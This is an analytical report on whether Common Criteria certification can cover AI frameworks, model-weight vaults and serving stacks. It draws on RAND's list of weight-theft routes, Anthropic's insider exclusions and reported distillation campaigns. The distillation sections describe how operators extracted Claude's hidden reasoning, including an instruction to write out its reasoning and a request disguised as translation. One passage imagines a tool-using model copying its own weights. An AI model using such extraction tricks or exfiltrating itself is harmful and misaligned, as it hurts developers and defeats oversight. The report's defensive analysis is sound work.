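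They also advise customers to decide how long they will rely on the result before asking for a reassessment, because attack methods evolve. sec-certs' *Huawei MindSpore 1.2* lists the certificate as active until 4 April 2027, with no maintenance updates. The certificate does not cover later releases of MindSpore.

### Where the documents disagree

MindSpore has a third component, MindInsight, which draws charts of a training run so that programmers can follow it and tune the model. Huawei lists MindInsight 1.2.0 among the components of the target of evaluation, gives the checksums of its installation files and includes its manual in the guidance. But earlier in the same document, Huawei calls it one of the "out of scope developer supporting tools". Brown and colleagues list it as a main component without comment. The two documents leave it unclear whether MindInsight is inside the boundary.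 The safest reading is that customers receive it with the certified product but that no requirement applies to it.

The documents also differ on whether MindSpore's functional requirements came from the standard's catalogue. Huawei claims conformance to "Part 2 extended", the correct label for a security target with requirements from outside the catalogue. Brown and colleagues report that the laboratory found MindSpore "Part 2 conformant", which would mean that every functional requirement came from the catalogue, when in fact none did. This is probably a clerical slip, and it does not affect the tests. But someone who read only the certification report would think that MindSpore had met established requirements, rather than ones Huawei had written for this evaluation.

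### The announcement

The project announced the result on its website, calling MindSpore the "World's First Trustworthy AI Framework Certified with CC EAL2+" and describing its abilities in model security, privacy protection and explainability. Under model security, the project listed adversarial evaluation and training, which the certificate covers, and model encryption, which Huawei never mentions in the security target. Under privacy protection, it listed differential privacy, which Huawei describes in the security target but sets no requirement for, and federated learning, a way of training on data that stays with its owners. Neither federated learning nor explainability appears in the security target.

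The announcement doesn't claim that SGS Brightsight evaluated any of the items it lists. But it puts the list on the same page as the certificate and doesn't mention that ordinary training and inference were out of scope. A reader would have to open the security target to learn that.

MindSpore also wrote that it had worked with SGS Brightsight to set the security objectives for AI frameworks, and that these provide standards for future evaluations. A laboratory with evaluation experience was a sensible partner for a first attempt, but the organisation that judged the product had also helped to decide what it should achieve, much as SAIC did for Windows 2000. The scheme reviewed the work independently, but it had no earlier AI framework to compare this one with.

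The product name on the certificate adds to the impression of breadth. TÜV Rheinland, whose Dutch subsidiary operates the certification body, certified the product simply as "MindSpore 1.2". Huawei could answer the standard's rule on misleading names by saying that it excluded uses of the product but kept the code inside the evaluation boundary, which is true except, perhaps, for MindInsight. The rule concerns unexamined parts of a product, so it doesn't help much when a developer narrows the evaluation by purpose.

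A later MindSpore article mentioned the certificate while promoting Huawei Cloud's text-recognition service. That service runs models on new images from customers, a use that Huawei had excluded from the evaluation.

### The five test threats

Applying the five test threats to MindSpore is useful because a frontier developer could build on a certified framework and mention the certificate to its customers. Huawei did not design the certificate for frontier systems, and it would be unfair to fault an image-model toolkit for not covering chatbots.

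| Test threat | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights by an outsider | Assumed | The IT environment keeps attackers away from everything stored or transmitted |
| Copying by an insider | Unmentioned | The assumption is about attackers gaining access, and an insider already has it |
| Copying of capabilities through normal access | Unmentioned | Huawei names the model's confidentiality as a possible goal of attack but sets no requirement |
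| Harmful use by a customer | Unmentioned | No listed threat concerns what people do with a model |
| Unauthorised action by the model itself | Unmentioned | The evaluated models only label images and have no tools to misuse |

None of the five threats is claimed. The insider row is debatable, since a generous reader could count a disloyal employee among the attackers the environment keeps out. Two threats would then be assumed.

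Harmful use is the oddest case because making images that fool a model is one of MindSpore's certified functions, so a working attack helped the product earn its certificate. Nothing in the security target stops a user from trying those images on someone else's system, though testing tools have always had this double use.

### The ISO projects that followed

No other developer has to use Huawei's class of requirements, and another company could write an easier one. Working Group 3 of the ISO/IEC subcommittee on information security, which maintains the Common Criteria text, is now writing shared rules for AI. In April 2024 it opened preliminary work item 25240 to study how the Common Criteria could apply to AI-based technology, and by March 2025 the item had produced two proposals. *WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF Nurnberg March 2026* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, 2026) describes the item, which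 remains open, as an incubator for AI evaluation projects.

One of the proposals became ISO/IEC 26160, on evaluating AI functionality. According to ISO's published scope, it mainly gives notes on how evaluators should apply the existing assurance requirements and methods to AI. It also "considers" functional requirements in an extended class for AI, like the one Huawei had written for itself. Voting on the proposal closed on 16 November 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC NP 26160*, a project record kept by the Serbian standards institute. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026) set deadlines of 12 June 2026 for the editors' first working draft and 31 July for the experts' comments. ISO lists the project at stage 20.00, meaning that the work is registered but publication is still far off.

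ISO/IEC 25959 deals with attack potential, a score for how much an attack demands of the attacker. Evaluators add up points for time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment, and leave out attacks that are too demanding for the level they are evaluating. The proposal, which the British Standards Institution published for comment as *ISO/IEC NP 25959*, explains why the generic points table fails for deep learning. Evaluators have to search public sources for known attacks, and between 2022 and 2024 about 2,750 papers had "adversarial attacks" in the title, against 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. Nobody can work through 2,750 papers in an evaluation that should take a few months.

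The new table would score attacks in terms that researchers already use, such as computing time, the number of queries to the model and whether the attacker knows its parameters. BSI sketches three cases:

- For low-risk personal uses, evaluators would concentrate on attackers who know little or nothing about the model.
- For an automated shop checkout, they would concentrate on physical tricks that have worked in the real world, such as a patch stuck on an expensive item so that the machine takes it for a cheap one.
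- For object detection in self-driving cars, they would assume an attacker with full knowledge of the model, its training data and its defences.

Huawei's list doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. Five of its eleven attacks assume that the attacker knows the model's parameters, a stronger assumption than the proposal would require for low-risk uses. All eleven alter digital files, so none resembles the patch in the shop. A shared table would at least have given SGS Brightsight an outside basis for choosing attacks. The pass mark would still have to come from the functional requirements in 26160, if the working group writes any, because attack potential rates the attacker and doesn't specify how often the model must be right.

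ISO/IEC started the 25959 project on 18 September 2025, and it is at the working-draft stage, with an update and comments due on the same dates as for 26160. The table is for image recognition, and the scope only allows other fields to use it if they wish. A committee on AI had proposed a project on trustworthy AI that overlapped with 26160, and it settled the overlap with the working group in March 2025. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *LS to CCUF March 2025* (2025) notes that the other proposal had also covered functional safety and legal compliance, which the working group regarded as outside its own work. A frontier developer that wanted to claim protection against harmful use would probably get little help from 26160, even once it is finished.

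## The weights file as the target

A frontier developer that wanted to certify something smaller than a whole framework could start with the weights, because a thief could cheaply misuse a model that was expensive to train. A report on securing weights by the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent in computing per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief would also escape any monitoring that the developer applies to its customers.

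### Why a file is hard to evaluate

Common Criteria defines a target of evaluation as software, firmware or hardware, and it is debatable whether a file of numbers is any of these. The standard accepts a binary file ready for download as one form of software target, which supports counting the weights as software. But the weights do nothing until another program loads them and combines them with a user's request.

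The bigger difficulty is finding something to test. Functional requirements describe what a target does, such as refusing a log-in or recording an event, and a file can't do either. The standard instead gives "the contents of a file or a server" as an example of an asset.

A model's refusals of harmful requests come from its weights, but a laboratory could test them only by running the model on serving software, which would then have to be part of the target. Refusals protect other people from the model's users, but they do nothing to stop someone from copying the file, and RAND considers it entirely feasible for a thief to use a copied model without restrictions.

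In practice, a "weights" certificate would cover the encryption software, key store, and access rules that protect the file. The weights themselves would be the data they protect. Laboratories have examined products of this kind for years, and the standard lists the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds keys, among its examples of targets. RAND recommends developing similar devices with an interface designed for machine learning.

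Even a vault depends on things that its evaluators wouldn't check. The standard's example of an objective for the operational environment is secure premises and processes for generating keys and loading them into the product. The standard also has no criteria for the mathematical strength of an encryption algorithm, so the national scheme has to assess that strength separately if it matters.

### Which copies count

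A developer has many copies and versions of a model's weights. During training it saves checkpoints, snapshots of the weights at intervals. Engineers later make compressed versions, which store each number less precisely to make the model cheaper to run, and fine-tuned variants, which get extra training for a particular purpose. When the model answers a request, the accelerators (the processors that do the arithmetic) hold a decrypted copy in memory, unless the developer uses special hardware that protects data while computing on it. RAND considers five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's own use, public service, and the premises of another organisation that runs the model itself.

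A target limited to the original weights file would omit compressed copies, which are the easiest to steal. RAND assumes that frontier models are easier to guard because the files run to terabytes, and at its second-highest security level it recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each. Copying the two-terabyte file at ten megabytes a second takes about 56 hours. If engineers compress each weight to half a byte, the copy takes about 14 hours, and the thief still gets most of the model's capabilities.

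A security target normally identifies files by their hash, a short string calculated from the contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a different one, so a hash is a good way to confirm that nobody has altered the evaluated file. But the compressed version, each checkpoint and each fine-tuned variant have different hashes, so a certificate tied to the evaluated file's hash covers none of them. A stolen copy has the same hash as the original, so the hash can't be used to find out how many copies exist or where they are.

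If the weights file were the target, each round of fine-tuning would produce a new product that needed a new evaluation or at least a reassessment. Certifying the vault avoids this, because the developer can replace the weights inside without changing the certified software. The certified protection then extends only to files in the vault. RAND treats extra, less secure copies as a separate attack route and warns that they can defeat otherwise comprehensive security.

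### The routes around the vault

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and national security officials, and compiled 38 ways an attacker could get the weights. Most are known to have been used in real attacks on other systems. RAND included the rest because most of the experts who commented thought them likely, or because several reported cases that were not public.

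The table lists RAND's nine groups. The third column, which is not from RAND, is a generous count of the routes that an evaluation of the vault could cover.

| Group of routes | Number | Within the vault | Examples outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 4, if the flaw is in the vault's own software | The same flaws on any other machine |
| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | 1: guessing passwords | Tricking an employee into giving a password away |
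| Breaking the access control system | 4 | 4 | |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | 1: wrong settings, since the guidance is part of the target | Extra copies with weaker protection |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 0 | Distillation, flaws in machine-learning software |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 1: signals leaking from the key store | Wiretaps |
| Physical access | 7 | 1: opening the key store's hardware | Armed break-in |
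| Supply chain | 3 | 1: outside code built into the vault | A supplier with access to information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 0 | Bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate |

That makes 13 of the 38 routes, though another reader could classify several of them differently. The other 25 would become assumptions in the security target or would not appear in it. A developer who left most of them out would be following the standard, because Common Criteria has no criteria for staff vetting, guards or procedures that don't relate directly to the product's security functions.

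RAND stresses that extra investment against one group of attack routes does not make up for gaps in another, so a higher assurance level for the vault wouldn't stop an attacker from bribing an engineer who has a key.

RAND also defined five security levels, which give people in AI security a common vocabulary for how well a developer protects its weights:

- **SL1** should stop amateurs.
- **SL2** should stop most professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort.
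- **SL3** should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
- **SL4** should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups.
- **SL5** could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it.

Unlike an assurance level, an SL describes the attacker that a developer's whole system should withstand, so a company could have a vault certified at EAL4 and still not reach SL2. A developer can't get a certificate for an SL, because RAND offers its lists of measures as guidance, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states.

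Later work covers in more detail distillation, the copying of a model's capabilities through its answers. RAND gave distillation one entry in the list, and its experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain. In September 2026 the American security agencies published an advisory on distillation that describes the techniques they had observed and the signs to look for.

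### Leaving attackers out

A developer can also narrow a claim by excluding some attackers from it. Common Criteria calls a flaw a residual vulnerability if only an attacker stronger than the evaluation assumes could exploit it, and a product can pass with such flaws.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has openly excluded some attackers, though its rules are unrelated to Common Criteria. Anthropic (2023) introduced a Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's safeguards to its capabilities. One set of safeguards, the ASL-3 Security Standard, concerns theft of the weights. The 2025 text requires Anthropic to assess whether it is "highly protected against non-state attackers". Anthropic first applied the standard in May 2025, as a precaution, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, this involved more than 100 security controls, aimed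 mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

A footnote to that announcement, quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with nation states unless they use attack methods that are already known. Until 14 May 2025, shortly before the announcement, the only insiders the policy explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who secretly work for a government. Anthropic then amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, and described this as a minor revision.

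The change looks less minor when the test threat is an insider copying the weights file. Anthropic still promised controls against "basic" insider risk, but it defined this as risk from people who have neither permanent nor temporary access to the systems that process the weights. This left out the employees best placed to copy the file. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so ASL-3 and SL3 don't provide the same protection despite sharing a number.

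In Anthropic's favour, it disclosed the exclusion in its public list of changes. It had also planned measures to hinder insiders, saying in October 2024 that it would require several people to authorise access to the weights, grant that access only temporarily, and hire outside teams to simulate insider attacks. A control can be useful even if nobody claims that it works against a particular attacker, but in a Common Criteria evaluation, a control that isn't tied to a requirement gives the buyer no assurance. RAND's experts disagreed about what adequate control would involve. Some insisted that a company had to reduce the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

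The exclusion of states may have been meant to be temporary. In earlier policy text, Anthropic expected a higher standard, one that would protect against theft by states, once models could greatly speed up AI research. But Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 as version 3.0, which introduced published safety roadmaps and reports that quantify risk. Version 3.3 has been in force since 26 May 2026. Anthropic doesn't say in its summaries of these versions which attackers are out of scope, so a buyer can't tell from them whether the 2025 exclusions still hold.

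### Copying the capabilities without the file

Companies routinely distil their own models by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, but a company can also distil a competitor's model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of carrying out such attacks on Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

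The numbers in Anthropic's next report were much larger. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) dates it to 10 September. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives these figures:

| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
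| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | June and July |

Anthropic normally shows users only summaries of Claude's reasoning. Alibaba's operators allegedly got around this by adding a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered. They could then use the reasoning to train Alibaba's Qwen models. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic accusa Alibaba e DeepSeek* describes another method, a request disguised as a translation job that asked the model to convert its earlier working notes into Japanese script.

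RAND's SL3 measures include limiting how many requests a customer can make with the same credentials. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day across more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. A limit strict enough to stop that would probably also affect customers who run automated software on Claude all day.

OpenAI reported a similar campaign on 30 September 2026 in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The company says the operators extracted its models' hidden reasoning without breaking its encryption, compromising a database or getting direct access to stored conversations. A vault around the weights would have worked as intended throughout, with only the serving software reading the file and the hash unchanged.

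China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with the accused companies and argued in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for limiting chip exports to China. It attributed the campaigns using internet addresses, request data and information from industry partners, most of which outsiders can't check. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI support the general accusation, naming six companies that they say have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Who did it matters little for the boundary, since any customer could collect answers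 in the same way.

It is harder to say how much capability the copying transferred, because the number of exchanges measures the effort and not what the other model learned. The agencies say that distillation considerably shortens development and cuts its cost, but they did not test this in an experiment. A thief with the weights gets the entire model at once, while a distiller has to train its own model and probably ends up with a weaker one.

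Most of the defences the agencies recommend concern user accounts and the model's answers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists closer identity checks, watching for accounts that run around the clock, and quietly sending suspected distillers to a weaker model. None of these measures involves the weights file. Account controls would also miss the logs of conversations that foreign buyers have been purchasing from legitimate users, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

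### Models with public weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. RAND notes that securing particular copies then no longer has any value, so certifying the developer's storage would serve no purpose. A hash of the file would still let downloaders check that nobody had tampered with their copy, though it would not keep the weights secret.

The same happens after a leak. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Distillation can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If a company distils a closed model into an open-weight one, some of the closed model's abilities become public even though its weights file does not.

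### A mock security target

A developer that wanted a quick certificate for its weights might write something like this:

The target of evaluation is Weights Vault 1.0, which consists of encryption software, a key store, access rules and an administrator's guide. The asset is the weights file with the hash given in the annex, and the threat is that an intruder with no authorised access reads or alters the stored file. The vault must keep the stored file encrypted, release the key only to accounts on the approved list, record each release, and reject any file whose hash differs from the one in the annex. The evaluation assumes that approved staff are trustworthy, that servers receiving the decrypted weights keep them secret, and that no copy of the weights exists outside the vault. The assurance level is EAL4.

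An evaluator could test all of the requirements, and the vault could pass every test. She would ask for the key from an account that isn't on the list, change one bit of the file and try to load it, and look for ways to extract the key from the store.

She might object to the last assumption, since a developer that trains and serves a model almost certainly has other copies. The developer could then assume instead that all other copies have equivalent protection, which is easier to accept, but she wouldn't test that either. The developer would probably also drop the hash soon, because each new version of the model would fall outside the certificate, and the vault would then protect any file an administrator chose to load.

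The assumptions are also harder than usual for a buyer to check. A company that bought the login product could inspect its own directory, but here the servers and staff belong to the AI developer, unless the customer runs the model on its own premises. A customer who pays for answers over the Internet can't inspect or control the conditions the certificate depends on.

| Test threat | Status | Reason |
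|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights by an outsider | Partly claimed, partly assumed | The vault guards the stored file, and the developer assumes that servers and other copies are safe |
| Copying by an insider | Assumed | Approved staff are trustworthy |
| Copying of capabilities through normal access | Unmentioned | The only threat concerns the file, which customers never touch |
| Harmful use by a customer | Unmentioned | No requirement concerns what the model does |
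| Unauthorised action by the model itself | Unmentioned | The model is part of the asset and isn't listed as a threat agent |

This is better than MindSpore's result, where the certificate claimed none of the five, and the developer could improve this result further with little effort. If the vault released a key only after two people had approved the request, and the security target listed a dishonest employee as a threat, the developer could partly claim protection against copying by an insider. Two employees working together could still take the file, and so could a single employee with access to the servers that run the model.

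The model's own actions are less clear-cut. If a model with access to tools tried to copy its own weights, the vault would block it like any other intruder, unless the model was using an approved account, such as the one the serving software needs to load the weights.

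## The serving stack as the target

The vault's protection ends when the serving software loads the decrypted weights, so a developer could draw the boundary around the serving stack instead. The target would then include the working copy of the weights and most of the components that customers can reach.

### One request, there and back

Suppose a phone asks a model in a data centre to summarise a long e-mail thread. Google runs a service for tasks like this, called Private AI Compute, and hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review it. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, describe the route a request takes:

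1. The phone encrypts the request and sends it through a relay that Cloudflare or Fastly operates, which hides the phone's internet address from Google.
2. A gateway, which Google calls the frontend server, accepts the connection and checks that it comes from a genuine device.
3. A scheduler picks the machines that will do the work.
4. A model server, the program that holds the weights in memory, runs the request on accelerators. Google uses its own chips, called TPUs.
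5. The answer goes back to the scheduler, which sends it to a filter. The filter checks it against Google's policies and looks for copyrighted text.
6. The phone receives the answer and decrypts it.

Data can also leave this route through logs, or through the copy of its memory that a crashing program can leave for engineers to study. Either may contain a customer's words. Many services also give the model tools, such as web search or code execution. The serving software passes the model's instruction to the tool and returns the result to the model, so one question may trigger dozens of requests to systems that other companies run.

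The developer could draw the boundary almost anywhere along this route. If it certified only the gateway, the result would resemble the login product, because an evaluator could test that the gateway rejects unauthorized users but would trust the machines behind it. A boundary around all the serving software would add the scheduler, the model server and the filter, but leave out the chips, the operating systems and the building. If the developer included the machines as well, it would need design documents from the companies that make the processors. Unless it builds its own chips, as Google does, its evaluation could easily stall, as Patel describes for boundaries that are too broad.

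### The precedent for leaving the platform out

The American scheme already has rules for certifying software separately from the operating system and hardware it runs on. NIAP's *Protection Profile for Application Software* (2023) defines the target as whatever the vendor puts in the installation package. The operating system, firmware and hardware are the platform, and the application is not accountable for security functions the platform performs. NIAP's examples of applications include office suites, PDF readers and apps in a cloud container, so serving software on Linux would probably qualify.

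NIAP lists four threats: an attacker may tamper with network traffic, eavesdrop on it, try to read stored data, or send malicious input from another program on the same machine. In the last case, the attacker controls only unprivileged software, meaning a program without an administrator's powers.

The profile also assumes that the platform is trustworthy, that administrators are neither careless nor hostile, and that the user is not "willfully negligent or hostile" and follows the organisation's security policy. The last assumption is reasonable for an office suite that a company gives to its staff. But a developer that claimed this profile for a public chatbot would be assuming that none of the millions of strangers using it wants help with a cyberattack.

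The developer can choose whether to list the model's weights as protected data. NIAP protects "sensitive data", which must include personal information, credentials and keys, and lets the developer name anything else. If the developer includes the weights, the evaluation tests how the software encrypts them in storage. The developer can't write new requirements for the model's behaviour, because NIAP demands exact conformance, which bars a security target from adding requirements. NIAP allows add-on modules for several kinds of product, including e-mail and VPN clients, but the 2023 version has none for serving AI models.

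### How a machine proves what it runs

Apple, Google and Meta have each built a service that aims to keep users' data private even from the people who administer the servers, so that users need less of the trust that NIAP's profile assumes. Google runs its gateway, scheduler and filter in enclaves. In an enclave, the processor isolates a program and protects its memory, for example by encrypting it, so that even someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read it.

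An enclave helps a distant user only if the user can tell that it is genuine and contains the right program. The technique for this is remote attestation, and in outline it works like this:

1. The processor calculates a hash of the software it has loaded, called a measurement.
2. The software creates a pair of keys, a public one for encrypting and a private one that stays in the enclave for decrypting.
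3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the public key, with a signature that others can trace to the chip's manufacturer.
4. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved software.
5. If both are right, the sender encrypts data with the public key, and only that enclave can read it.

Attestation shows which program is running and that the chip is real. A program with a bug that copies e-mails into a log will still produce a valid attestation report, so somebody has to examine the program itself. In Common Criteria terms, attestation identifies the target but does not replace its evaluation.

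The attestation process also needs examining. For example, a verifier has to know that an attestation report is recent, or an attacker could replay one that the machine produced before it was compromised. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) rated missing freshness guarantees as a high-severity flaw in Meta's system for running AI features on WhatsApp messages. The flaw was one of 28 issues, of which eight were high severity, four medium, four low and twelve informational. The audit became public in April 2026, and CyberInsider (2026) writes that Meta had dealt with all the issues before releasing the feature.

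Systems also differ in who verifies the servers. An Apple device sends private requests only to machines whose software measurements appear in a transparency log, a record of approved software. A phone that uses Google's service doesn't check the report, so its user trusts one part of Google to check another. The phone relies on a fixed public key, and a Google service called Keystore uses the matching private key only for servers verified by Borg Prime, Google's central system for assigning work to machines.

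### What EY examined at Apple

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple's 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, says the system may use personal data only to answer the request, must keep none of it afterward, and must not make it available to anyone but the user, "not even to Apple staff, not even during active processing". *PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, calls the design far better than many others but points out that the promise to keep nothing can hold only while Apple uses the system for inference, because training models there would retain data.

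The accounting firm EY (2026) examined how Apple admits new machines to the system, a process Apple calls provisioning, for the year to 30 April 2026. Before a machine can serve users, it must pass five checks, including that its hardware and software are intact. Apple also confirms that the machine arrived unaltered from the factory, and several people must take part. An offline certificate authority signs a certificate for the machine only after these steps. The rest of the design depends on this process, because a phone would trust a tampered machine that had a genuine certificate. EY concluded that Apple's controls were effective.

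EY clearly stated the limits of its narrow scope. It gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, or on Apple's wider cybersecurity programme. It also did not examine physical security at the Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC buildings that house some of the machines. Apple says it reviews those companies' audit reports every year, which is more than a security target requires for an assumption, but readers have only Apple's word for this.

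Apple also chose the criteria, much as a developer writes its own security target. It selected security, processing integrity and confidentiality from a professional catalogue that also covers availability and privacy. Readers might have expected a service sold on its privacy to claim the privacy criteria too, although the confidentiality criteria presumably cover some of the same ground. EY intended its report only for Apple, members of Apple's security research programme and business customers. Ordinary iPhone owners may read it on condition that they do not rely on it.

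Owners may get more from what Apple publishes itself. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes documentation and tools that let outsiders study the system, and Apple pays rewards for flaws they find. Researchers can use these tools to look for problems that no auditor was asked to consider, though nobody is obliged to look.

### What NCC Group examined at Google

NCC Group's review was more technical. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it in 2025, including 15 on the public report. They reviewed the overall architecture, then looked closely at the gateway's source code, the encrypted connections, the relay, the log of approved software, and the rules on crash reports and outgoing connections.

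The consultants reported eleven findings, three of medium risk, four low and four informational. Two of the medium ones would let an attacker exhaust a program's memory. The third could let someone inside Google use timing to match a person's log-in to the request that follows, if nobody else is using the service at that moment. Google replied that its many users create enough noise to hide individuals, and the consultants understood that a fix was under development.

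Google excluded from the review the AMD technology that isolates the enclaves and the phone apps that use the service. The consultants also did not review the implementation of ALTS, Google's protocol for encrypting traffic between its own servers. These limits are sensible for a 100-day review, but the system's privacy depends on all three.

Anderson and colleagues report limits on what they could confirm within the scope. They had no access to Google's deployment systems, so they watched over a shared screen while Google crashed three programs, to check that none left a copy of its memory. They relied on Google's statement that only those three programs handle raw user data. They quickly reviewed more than 370 connections to other Google services, with little background on what each one did. Only people with internal access from Google can check whether the approved software is what is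 running, although Google plans to let outside experts check too.

Overall, they thought Google had robustly limited the risk to user data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" to expose it, for instance by having Borg Prime approve a modified gateway. They considered this unavoidable. A chip needs access to data to compute on it, so users must trust whoever built the chip. In theory, a server could compute on encrypted data, or several independent companies could each compute on a disguised share. But these methods currently work only for simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, and a modern model needs millions to billions of times more computation.

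In a technical brief on Private AI Compute, Google wrote that an external auditor had "validated that our system design meets strict privacy and security guidelines". That sentence fairly summarizes the consultants' opinion of the design, but it doesn't mention that the AMD platform was out of scope. Google did call the review a first step, and Trail of Bits lists a further audit of the service for September 2026.

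### Private for users, open on weights and misuse

The main attacker in these designs is a rogue administrator who wants to read users' messages. At a frontier developer, the same administrator might also copy the weights. Enclaves could make that harder too, but Apple's and Google's privacy goals concern user data, and neither review assessed how well the system protects the weights. A tester who looks only for ways that e-mails could leak may never check how the weights get from storage to the accelerator.

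Privacy protections can also make misuse harder to detect. Google's relay and its short sessions are meant to prevent anyone from telling whether two requests came from the same person. This benefits honest users, but a developer would have to connect requests to detect distillation or a customer splitting a cyberattack into fifty harmless-looking questions.

Google kept some control by limiting how many times a device may ask for access. One of the informational findings was that a determined user could get past the limit by extracting the keys that identify a genuine phone, and then send as many requests as they liked. The consultants thought this would cost more than it earned. That is probably right for someone who wants free e-mail summaries, but a company that wants to copy a frontier model's abilities has much more to gain.

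The serving stack also cannot guarantee how the model will behave. If the measurement included the weights, a customer could use attestation to verify exactly which model was answering, but still wouldn't know what that model would do with a password or a tool. Google limits which services its programs may contact, which could restrain a model with tools, but its team told the consultants that these limits are an extra layer and that a malicious program could ignore them.

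### A product that nobody installs

Customers of a hosted model have nothing to install and no guidance to follow. The developer runs the only deployment and can change it at any time, so customers have no settings to compare with the evaluated configuration. Patel regards this as an open problem. If a developer updated its serving software every week, the evaluated version would be about 26 versions out of date by the end of a six-month evaluation.

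He suggests that a scheme could either certify the process that produces the software and evaluate a sample of the versions, or certify a small, stable core and let the rest change. Neither approach is ready for a scheme to use, and under either one a certificate would mean less than it does now. With the second, the developer would also have to choose what goes in the core. The gateway's encryption code changes rarely and would be an easy choice, but it has little to do with most of the five test threats.

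The schemes have started to adapt. In a March 2022 draft, the CC in the Cloud Technical Work Group (2022) wrote that the Common Criteria did not yet have a defined and accepted method for cloud evaluations. The group, now called the CC in the Cloud Technical Community, includes certification bodies, laboratories and vendors, and reports that it published its first public guidance on these evaluations in February 2024. Common Criteria Portal's *CC in the Cloud* says that the standard's development board supports the work, although the group doesn't meet the criteria for a full international technical community.

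The group deals with IT products that operate in a cloud, and said in 2022 that it did not intend to replace certification of services. This is a large restriction for a frontier developer. The developer could perhaps certify its serving software as a product that runs in a data centre, but its customers buy a service, which includes staff who answer alarms and decide when to change the model.

Evaluators in the United States have already tried to evaluate a cloud product. Applus+ Laboratories' *Common Criteria Certification for Cloud Services* reports that the relevant protection profile, for software that manages a company's mobile devices, mentioned cloud environments but had no requirements or tests written for them. This made exact conformance difficult, and NIAP acknowledged that some of the issues needed more discussion. Corsec's *Common Criteria Evaluations for Cloud-Based SaaS Products*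 reports that NIAP now has a policy that allows such evaluations. Its topics include platform functionality and the evaluated configuration, the two points where a hosted model fits the standard worst.

Attestation could help confirm that a server is still in its evaluated configuration. Patel recommends that every certified device have a command its administrator can run to check this. A phone that checks a server's measurement does almost the same thing remotely, and it could refuse any server whose software was not on a list of certified versions.

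The first time the developer had to fix a serious flaw, it could either add the repaired version to the list without waiting for an evaluator, in which case the list would no longer mean "certified", or keep running the flawed version until the evaluator had finished. Apple avoids this dilemma by approving the software itself, so its devices check for Apple's approval rather than an evaluator's.

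The log of approved software may also miss security settings. NCC Group's consultants were unsure whether some of Google's programs read these settings from separate packages that the log does not track. If so, a program could have the right measurement and still run with the wrong settings.

### One model, several clouds

Frontier developers commonly sell the same model directly and through several cloud companies. The weights may be identical, but each cloud has its own gateway, scheduler, logs and staff, and often different accelerators. A customer of one cloud can therefore learn very little from a certificate for the stack in another.

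Apple's Private Cloud Compute is an example of one service on two stacks. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run in Google's data centres. Apple's original machines use its own chips and a cut-down version of iOS. The Google version uses Intel processors, NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, Google's Titan security chip and open-source host software that the two companies wrote together (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). Apple says its privacy requirements are exactly the same on both.

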